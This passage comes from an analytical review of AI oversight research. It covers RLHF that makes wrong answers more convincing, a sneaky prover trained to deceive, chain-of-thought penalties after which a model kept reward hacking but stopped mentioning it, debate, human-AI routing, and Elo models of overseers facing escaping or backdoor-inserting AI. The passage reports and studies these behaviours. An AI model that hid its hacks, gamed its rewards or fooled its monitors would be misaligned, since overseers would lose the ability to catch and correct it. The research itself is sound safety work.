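The experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be. In the setting with the general reward, about half the answers were wrong both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Accepted errors therefore rose from roughly 22% of all answers (0.48 × 0.467) to 35% (0.50 × 0.702). If people had accepted the corrected model's wrong answers at the same 70.2% rate, its higher accuracy would have reduced accepted errors to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702), slightly below the level before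 training. The corrected model's errors might also have been less convincing than that, but finding out would require a new human study.

The programming result is more credible because no one has shown that it disappears when the training is fixed, and because rewarding a model for passing a few easy tests is close to how developers train coding models. But the evidence is limited to ten students and one small model from 2023 or 2024.

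The dispute also suggests when to expect trouble. Training made answers more persuasive in a setting where the model had little chance of being right and the reward couldn't distinguish right from wrong. When Chandna and colleagues created the opposite conditions, training made the model more accurate. A developer would normally want to avoid the first situation, but that may be hard at the limits of a model's ability. In the plan for honest models in the previous section, for example, people can't check the answers that matter most, and the model may not know them either.

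Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their doubts concern the paid annotators that most RLHF relies on, whose task differs from that of users. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which Fluri later co-wrote with other researchers, argues that many studies of deception and similar behaviour read too much into what models do, partly because of weak datasets and experimental design.

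### Training models to be easy to check

If training can make errors harder to see, it might also be able to make them easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, including Jan Leike, tried this in the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used "legibility" to mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check.

They first showed that a model trained only to reach correct answers to school mathematics problems wrote solutions that were harder to follow. People checking these solutions with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes. No rater had pushed the model to write unclearly, but its reward did not depend on anyone understanding the solution.

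Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
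3. The verifier trains again, now with the sneaky solutions included, and the game repeats.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting solutions just because they sound confident. As the verifier learns to detect each trick, the helpful prover has to write solutions whose correctness a weak checker can confirm. The hope was that solutions that are easy for a small model to check would also be easy for a hurried person to check. This held in the experiment, where people became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions as training progressed.

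People also became less accurate at checking the sneaky solutions. This is separate evidence that training can make wrong outputs more convincing, though here the researchers had trained the model to do that. The method therefore also produces a model that is skilled at deceiving people. A user who gets only helpful solutions is better off, but she has to trust that the developer has switched off the sneaky role.

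Training the helpful prover to be legible left it less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often each model is wrong and how often people miss its mistakes. Suppose a model trained only for correctness gets 5% of its answers wrong and people miss 60% of the mistakes, so 3% of its answers are accepted errors. A more legible model that gets 8% wrong would still be safer if people missed only a quarter of its mistakes, because accepted errors would fall to 2%. For work no one will check, the more accurate model is better.

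The game also needs ground truth to train the verifier. Research plans have none, so the verifier could learn only what people already believe about good plans.

Later work has found the same loss of clarity in more capable systems. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them mostly on whether the answer is right. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that many such models drift into partly unreadable text while reasoning, then return to normal prose for the answer. A user who sees only the answer would not know that the reasoning was partly unreadable.

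### Penalties on written reasoning

Overseers would like to read a model's reasoning because models often write down that they are about to take a shortcut, such as weakening a test. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing such plans. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

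In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

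Someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. As a rough estimate, if the 26% rise in suspicious features meant 26% more hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would rise from about 11 to about 46, so an overseer who relied on the reasoning to find hacks would miss about four times as many.

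Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them. The accident happened in a small run that contributed to no production model, so its effect in a full-scale run might be larger or smaller. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

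If a hack earns a reward and mentioning it reduces that reward, training will favour hacks that go unmentioned, even if the model never planned to hide anything, just as it favoured Wen's programs that passed simple tests. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when told to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

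A penalty like this could harm some uses of the reasoning more than others. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses another accident of the same type. In one case it considers, researchers could probably still use the reasoning to spot a model about to do something damaging. They would have more trouble learning about the model itself, because the training might have suppressed signs of misalignment that they would otherwise have found and investigated.

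The programmer can therefore rely on the model's tidy account of how it fixed the billing system only as much as she can rely on the training behind it. If a developer has ever rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks, finding nothing suspicious in that reasoning is weaker evidence than the programmer might think.

### Errors that experts still catch

People can still find fault with the best models' open-ended work. Epoch AI gave models real tasks from its own staff and judged the results by hand, using the standard it applies to employees. The first round, in October 2026, used six models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.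 Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

Newer models did no better in that last respect. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

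Some of the faults were obvious, such as a chart too cluttered to communicate anything, but others were harder to spot. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. To catch the mistake, the grader had to ask why the runs had failed, which is the kind of understanding that earlier sections called reconstruction.

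These graders were much better placed to judge than Wen's evaluators. They assessed work that they and their colleagues do regularly, against a standard they had set themselves, and they weren't limited to a few minutes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because people can be easily fooled about a story they haven't had time to read and still judge work in their own field strictly.

Hand grading can't measure the false positive rate, though, because these tasks have no answer key. Any flawed work that convinced the grader counted as meeting the requirement, so the scores are more likely to be too high than too low.

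The balance could also change one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Once most charts are good, catching a misleading one will depend on a reviewer who has little reason to expect it. The models would not be ideal replacements for that reviewer, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

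## Whether AI assistance restores the human check

A reviewer who misses a flaw may still recognise it once someone points it out. Suppose the programmer asks a second model what is wrong with the fix for double charges and gets the answer that a badly timed crash would lose a charge. She would not have thought of this, but she can confirm it in a few minutes by reading the relevant lines.

Research on scalable oversight tries to make this kind of help dependable. A model can critique another model's output, or two models can argue for opposite answers in front of a person, who still makes the decision. With a good helper, she will usually decide better than she would alone, because the helper knows things she doesn't. It is much harder for her to decide better than the helper would alone. If she doesn't, the shop could let the helper approve the changes without making more mistakes. Researchers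 call it complementarity when a person and a model judge better together than either does alone, because they make different mistakes.

### Written critiques

Training a model to critique code is hard because nobody has a list of the flaws it should find. To get around this, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The programmers described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic model missed it at least once in three attempts. Raters who knew of at least one bug in the altered code then compared several critiques of it. The OpenAI team used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

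The human reviewers in the study had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to people's in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the libraries or because the bugs were hard to see. The researchers have no doubt that some people could have beaten the models of 2024.

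CriticGPT also reports bugs that don't exist. Reviewers who started from its draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own critiques, and contained fewer invented bugs. The reviewers mostly filtered out false alarms and apparently seldom found a bug that CriticGPT had overlooked.

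A critic also has to keep up with the models whose work it examines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models are better critics but also write outputs that are harder to criticise. It isn't clear which effect will be stronger as models improve.

### Non-experts with a model's help

Researchers can test whether AI assistance works only where someone knows the right answers, but people need it most where nobody does. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a way around this called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts use the model to get the most reliable answers they can, without consulting experts or anything experts have written, and experts score the answers at the end. The non-experts are in the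 position everyone may one day be in with a more capable model, except that someone can check their final answers.

Bowman and colleagues used a simpler version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with a model and then answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. With the model's help, they scored about 10 points higher than the model did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

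Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation for some of the gain. Participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly when they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. This would be expected if the successful participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. But people may also have talked longer with the model about harder questions, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

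Copying the model's answers could explain a large gain over the model alone. Suppose a participant knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 65% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. If she copies the model whenever she doesn't know the answer, she scores 75.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65), about ten points more than the model, without judging any of its arguments. If the model were right 95% of the time, copying would put her only 1.5 points ahead of it.

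For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer from memory, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told the 192 participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. Half had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly so overall.

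In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation and didn't change it. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Neither method would help much against a model that is consistently wrong, and Wen's experiment suggests that training can make wrong arguments more consistent.

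The second study gave people much more time. After reading GPT-4's answer, 106 freelancers researched each of 48 questions online for about twenty minutes. Half of them also had a list of points that GPT-4 suggested looking into. For every wrong answer, experts had judged that at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Yet people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. After about sixteen hours of research per person, both groups were roughly as accurate as GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched, including the wrong ones.

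### Debate before a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each model has a strong incentive to find and explain the flaws in its opponent's claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The method depends on a lie being harder to defend than to expose.

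*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, whose results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text. On those tasks, AI judges that heard a debate did not consistently beat AI judges that answered the question without one. The programmer's problem with the encryption code is of this second kind, because she can see all the code but doesn't know enough to judge it.

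Later experiments with human judges have compared debate with a single adviser, a model that researchers assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using claims about COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

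The small change with a single adviser is the net result of many judges being persuaded in both directions. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and only 49% of these judges were still right at the end. In 83 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and 75% of the judges accepted the correction. Judges therefore followed the adviser more readily when it was right, but it still persuaded about half of them when it was wrong.

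Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of at most a hundred words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people with a single adviser stayed close to 50%. The rise is less impressive than it looks because there were only two possible answers and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. If every judge had guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to 50%. In another version, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

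Pooling the judges' answers helped more. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Replacing them with AI models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people, which reached 78.5%.

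An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline for judging debate. Most people use models that are right far more often, so debate has to produce more accurate answers than they would get by accepting the model's answer. The closest test with people is the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where participants who had read arguments for both answers scored 73% and the model scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues add that Kenton's AI judges did better with debate when the model they were overseeing was wrong, and worse when it was right.

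### Evidence without a verdict

People can improve the check if they mainly see the questions on which the model is unreliable. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

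The researchers ran the fact-checker fifty times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Using the people's votes for just those sentences added about thirty correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the cut-off that gave the best result on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

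They also tried nine ways of helping the raters. When raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Only showing them the search results and selected quotations, without a verdict, did significantly better than no help. With this help, raters were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right, compared with 71.3% without help. On the sentences it got wrong, they scored 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference.

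Sending the uncertain sentences to raters who had these quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds. In a later round, raters with no help had improved so much that the same division of labour reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the help as people's skills change.

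The gain nearly vanished on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on subjects from doctoral science to spotting deception. Using the answer from whichever was more confident, the person or the AI, gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person. Splitting a task into smaller questions helped with reading and fact-finding, but not with spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

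### How many errors people could correct

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, carried out the largest test so far on tasks that resemble safety work. They took 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some were about whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying, and others were about facts, reasoning, bias or people's preferences. Three people judged each item without help, three with one form of AI help and three with another. In all, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and took its most common answer as the committee's answer.

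Let A = 1 if the model is right about an item and 0 if it is wrong, and let H be the same for the committee. Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

opportunity = P(H = 1, A = 0)

risk = P(H = 0, A = 1)

Opportunity is the share of items on which using the people's answer would correct a mistake by the model, and risk is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A router is a rule that decides whose answer to use for each item. An ideal router would pick a right answer whenever either side had one, so its accuracy would be the model's accuracy plus the opportunity.

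The model, Claude Sonnet, was right on 65.3% of items and the unaided committees on 62.5%. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while the model was right and the committees wrong on 15.5% (the risk). An ideal router would therefore score 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). A router that sent a random half of the items to the committees would gain half the opportunity but lose half the risk items, so accuracy would drop below the model's own score, to 63.9% (65.3 + 6.35 − 7.75).

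The mistakes overlapped more than they would have by chance. If the two sides had erred independently, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of the items that the model got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7% of all items. The difference between that and the actual 12.7% is the covariance of their errors:

P(both wrong) − P(H = 0) × P(A = 0) = 0.220 − 0.375 × 0.347 ≈ 0.090.

Even so, people gave better second opinions than another model did. On the test items, an ideal router choosing between Claude Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% accuracy. Pairing either model with people instead would have raised that to between 78.1% and 79.1%. A company that replaced its human reviewers with a second model of similar accuracy could therefore lose corrections without being able to detect the loss from accuracy scores.

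This room for improvement comes partly from how Shi and colleagues chose their datasets. They looked for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. They rejected a dataset that tested finding hidden flaws in code because the model already scored 95.8%, leaving people at most 4.2% of its answers to correct. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks that models often fail, and the figure may be much smaller in everyday use.

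### Help that removed useful corrections

One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification but without the model's ranking or confidence. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the share of all items on which the committees would have corrected it fell from about 12.7% to 7.1%.

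The full breakdown follows from the published figures:

| Outcome | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only the model right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

With AI help, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The best result any router could achieve dropped from 78.0% to 72.4%, although the committees' accuracy changed little.

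The other form of help split each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers that Gemini was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong. On the cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reading its answers.

When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the dataset about lying models, and 16% on the one about people's preferences. The effect on dangerous robot plans is the most worrying for safety. Committees recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans that were described in detail when they had no help, but only 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, so they missed nearly twice as many. They became more accurate about safe plans, but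 for anyone living with the robot, that wouldn't make up for missing more unsafe ones.

Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On factual questions, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the model that wrote them had no search engine, while the model the researchers scored had one.

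Several limitations make it unclear how much the help itself caused. The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, and a security engineer might be better at rejecting a wrong suggestion about her own system. The three conditions come from separate studies, and the records don't show that people were assigned to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each form of help also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. The committees' answers were scored against the answers Sonnet or Gemini produced alone, which weren't always the ones the raters had seen.

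Scoring details can affect the measured results as much as the AI help does. Some early data had about seven unaided ratings per factual question but about three with help. A larger panel usually votes more accurately, so the unaided committees looked better than they were. In another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers without warning because people had typed them in an unexpected format. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems before calculating their results. A company that compares its own reviewers with and without AI help could easily make the same mistakes without noticing.

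### Deciding when to listen to the person

Even the corrections people make unaided are useful only if someone can identify them. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. For each, they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. On average, routing still scored 0.3 points worse than always relying on the better of the two, human or AI.

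The confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. When a right and a wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers also trained routers on the internal activity of a small open model, but none consistently beat the better of the two sides, human or AI, working alone. Another router followed written rules about the kinds of question on which people had done better in the study by Xu and colleagues. It scored slightly worse than the AI alone, so people's strengths on one set of tasks did little to predict their strengths on another.

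Routing by confidence is also a safety risk because people see only the items on which the model reports low confidence, so nobody checks the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. A deceptive model could get a bad answer past its reviewers just by reporting high confidence. Some items should therefore go to people regardless of the model's reported confidence.

Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence instead of verdicts, as Jain and colleagues did, and asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. The programmer could do both by writing down how she thinks the double-charge fix might fail before she reads the critic's comments, then asking the critic for a test that makes the program fail. Such a test would convince her even if she didn't trust the critic. If the critic finds nothing, she still has her own list of possible failures.

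### Oversight as the capability gap grows

The experiments with people compare a few models at one moment. Engels and colleagues instead ask how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the overseer's score is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

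p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance when the scores are equal, about 24% when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These scores are for one particular game, and Engels and colleagues relate them to a model's general ability g, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena. They expect two plateaus. Below some level g₁, a model can't really play the game, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. In between, its score in the game rises in a straight line:

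- E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

The slope α measures how much a model's score in the game rises with each extra point of general ability. The researchers first checked this with a simple counting game, in which players take turns to raise a count by one to four and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, 21 is within reach on the next turn. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. Once a model has worked out this strategy, more general ability doesn't help, and the scores did level off among the strongest models.

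Models then played four games that are closer to oversight. In Mafia, a group tries to identify the player secretly working against it. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model inspects a program for hidden behaviour that another model may have added. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

The slopes differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which is the pattern an overseer would want. In Backdoor Code, the model that altered the program gained more from general ability than the model that inspected it. An oversight method that works today could therefore improve or fail as both sides become more capable, depending on the task.

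### Chains of overseers

If the gap is too large for one overseer, a developer could try to cross it in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Call the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system D, and the gap between their scores in the game d. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the opponent's lead at every step is d − D + D/n. The chain then succeeds with probability

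[1 / (1 + 10^((d − D + D/n)/400))]ⁿ.

If D = 400 and d = 0, the final system is far more capable in general than the first overseer, but it is only as good at escaping oversight as that overseer is at providing it.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |

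Smaller steps are easier, but each one is another chance to fail. Two steps are best here, and even then the chain fails more than 40% of the time. Splitting the task into steps helps only because this game favours the overseer when both sides have the same general ability. If the game favoured neither side, d would also be 400. One step would then succeed about 9% of the time, and two steps less than 6%.

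Using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames at a general gap of 400. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

Even a much better rate might not be enough if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round fails with probability p and a single failure means losing control for good, the chance of keeping control through k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. With one round a month and a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control drops below half in just under six years. The formula leaves out the possibility that people could notice and repair some failures.

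The overseers in all four games were AI models, so these rates don't measure how often a person would succeed. The opponents misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. Playing an escaping AI in a story is also very different from escaping, and the hidden behaviour in the programs was often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues treat the steps of a chain as independent, although a flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer worse.

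A single score for each side also can't measure complementarity. On the items that Shi and colleagues collected, the committees and Sonnet differed by less than three points, so their Elo scores based on accuracy would be almost level. Those scores would not show that people could have corrected more than a third of Sonnet's mistakes, or that this share fell to about a fifth among people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions first.

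## How volume and loss of skill weaken human review

People can also miss errors in work they understand well. The programmer at the shop can usually find the flaw in a fix to billing dates if she spends ten minutes on it. If a model sends her thirty fixes a day, reviewing them takes five hours. At ninety a day, the same five hours give her just over three minutes for each, and she approves some that she would have rejected a month ago.

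After a year or two she may also be less able to check the fixes, because the model writes them all and she never works through the awkward dates herself. A second reviewer would allow more time for each change, but wouldn't bring back a skill that nobody at the shop practises any more.

### More code and fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review long before models produce work that experts can't understand. To look for signs of this, they measured public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and others can comment on individual lines before anyone merges it.

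The study covered 2,135 projects from 224 organisations, including all the public projects of 179 AI developers. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700. For changes with no trace of AI, the share that another person reviewed stayed at roughly 80%. But reviewers wrote far fewer comments for each line of code. The first two rows of this table follow from the study's monthly totals:

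| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer. In June 2026, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments as in an average month of early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. Part of that growth came from new projects joining the sample, though comments per line fell by about as much in the 332 projects that were active throughout.

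Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. These accounts produced 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of the accounts' changes at first and 20% by June 2026. In the projects that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% in June, so newer projects account for much of the fall. The researchers picked these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether AI had written the code.

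Comments are a rough measure of attention. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, and automatic reviewers may now make many of the small remarks that people used to. The line counts also include generated files that nobody would normally read. The study could detect AI only when a tool left a trace, which it found in 17% of changes by the end. The column for changes without a trace must therefore include a lot of AI-written code, which could explain why comments became sparser there too.

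The figures are consistent with the claim that reviewers now receive more work than they can check carefully, but they don't show how many errors reviewers missed. Companies that develop AI also work differently from public projects, and most of the evidence about them comes from what their staff have said.

### Accounts from staff at AI companies

In a company report quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, one Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the model read what another had written, and that people had still been reading the code a model generation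 or so earlier.

These are a few striking remarks in a paper that argues for more oversight, and they can't show how common the experience is. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) gathers many more accounts from software practitioners, but it can't show this either, because it includes only sources that discuss the loss of understanding.

Anthropic has warned that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. This bottleneck doesn't harm safety as long as the company waits for the reviewers, but the earlier Amdahl's law calculation shows how tempting it becomes to hurry them.

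### Paying people to look for rare errors

Reviewers may also become less attentive even when they have plenty of time, because looking for rare errors is tedious and usually turns up nothing. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

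Suppose a careful check takes £2 worth of the programmer's effort and catches every error. Her manager can't see how hard she looks, so he pays her a bonus for each approved change that turns out to be right. If the model gets 10% of its changes wrong, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 90% to 100%. The bonus has to be at least £20 for that extra 10% chance to be worth £2 to her. The minimum bonus rises to £200 if the model gets 1% wrong, and to £2,000 if it gets 0.1% wrong.

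Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, state the general rule. If p is the model's error rate and pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the expected payment that keeps a reviewer working at a given level is at least

C × 1/p,

where C depends on the level of effort. More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a perfect month, may slow the increase, but Yin and colleagues prove that no payment based only on accuracy can stop it.

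A better model can leave the shop worse off. Suppose each error that gets through costs £5,000. With the older model, which is wrong 10% of the time, the shop pays £20 a change for careful review and no errors get through. With the newer one, which is wrong 1% of the time, it can either pay £200 a change for careful review or skip it and lose an average of £50 a change to errors. The shop would do best to keep the older model. If it switched to the newer one, it would stop checking, because careful review would cost more than the errors.

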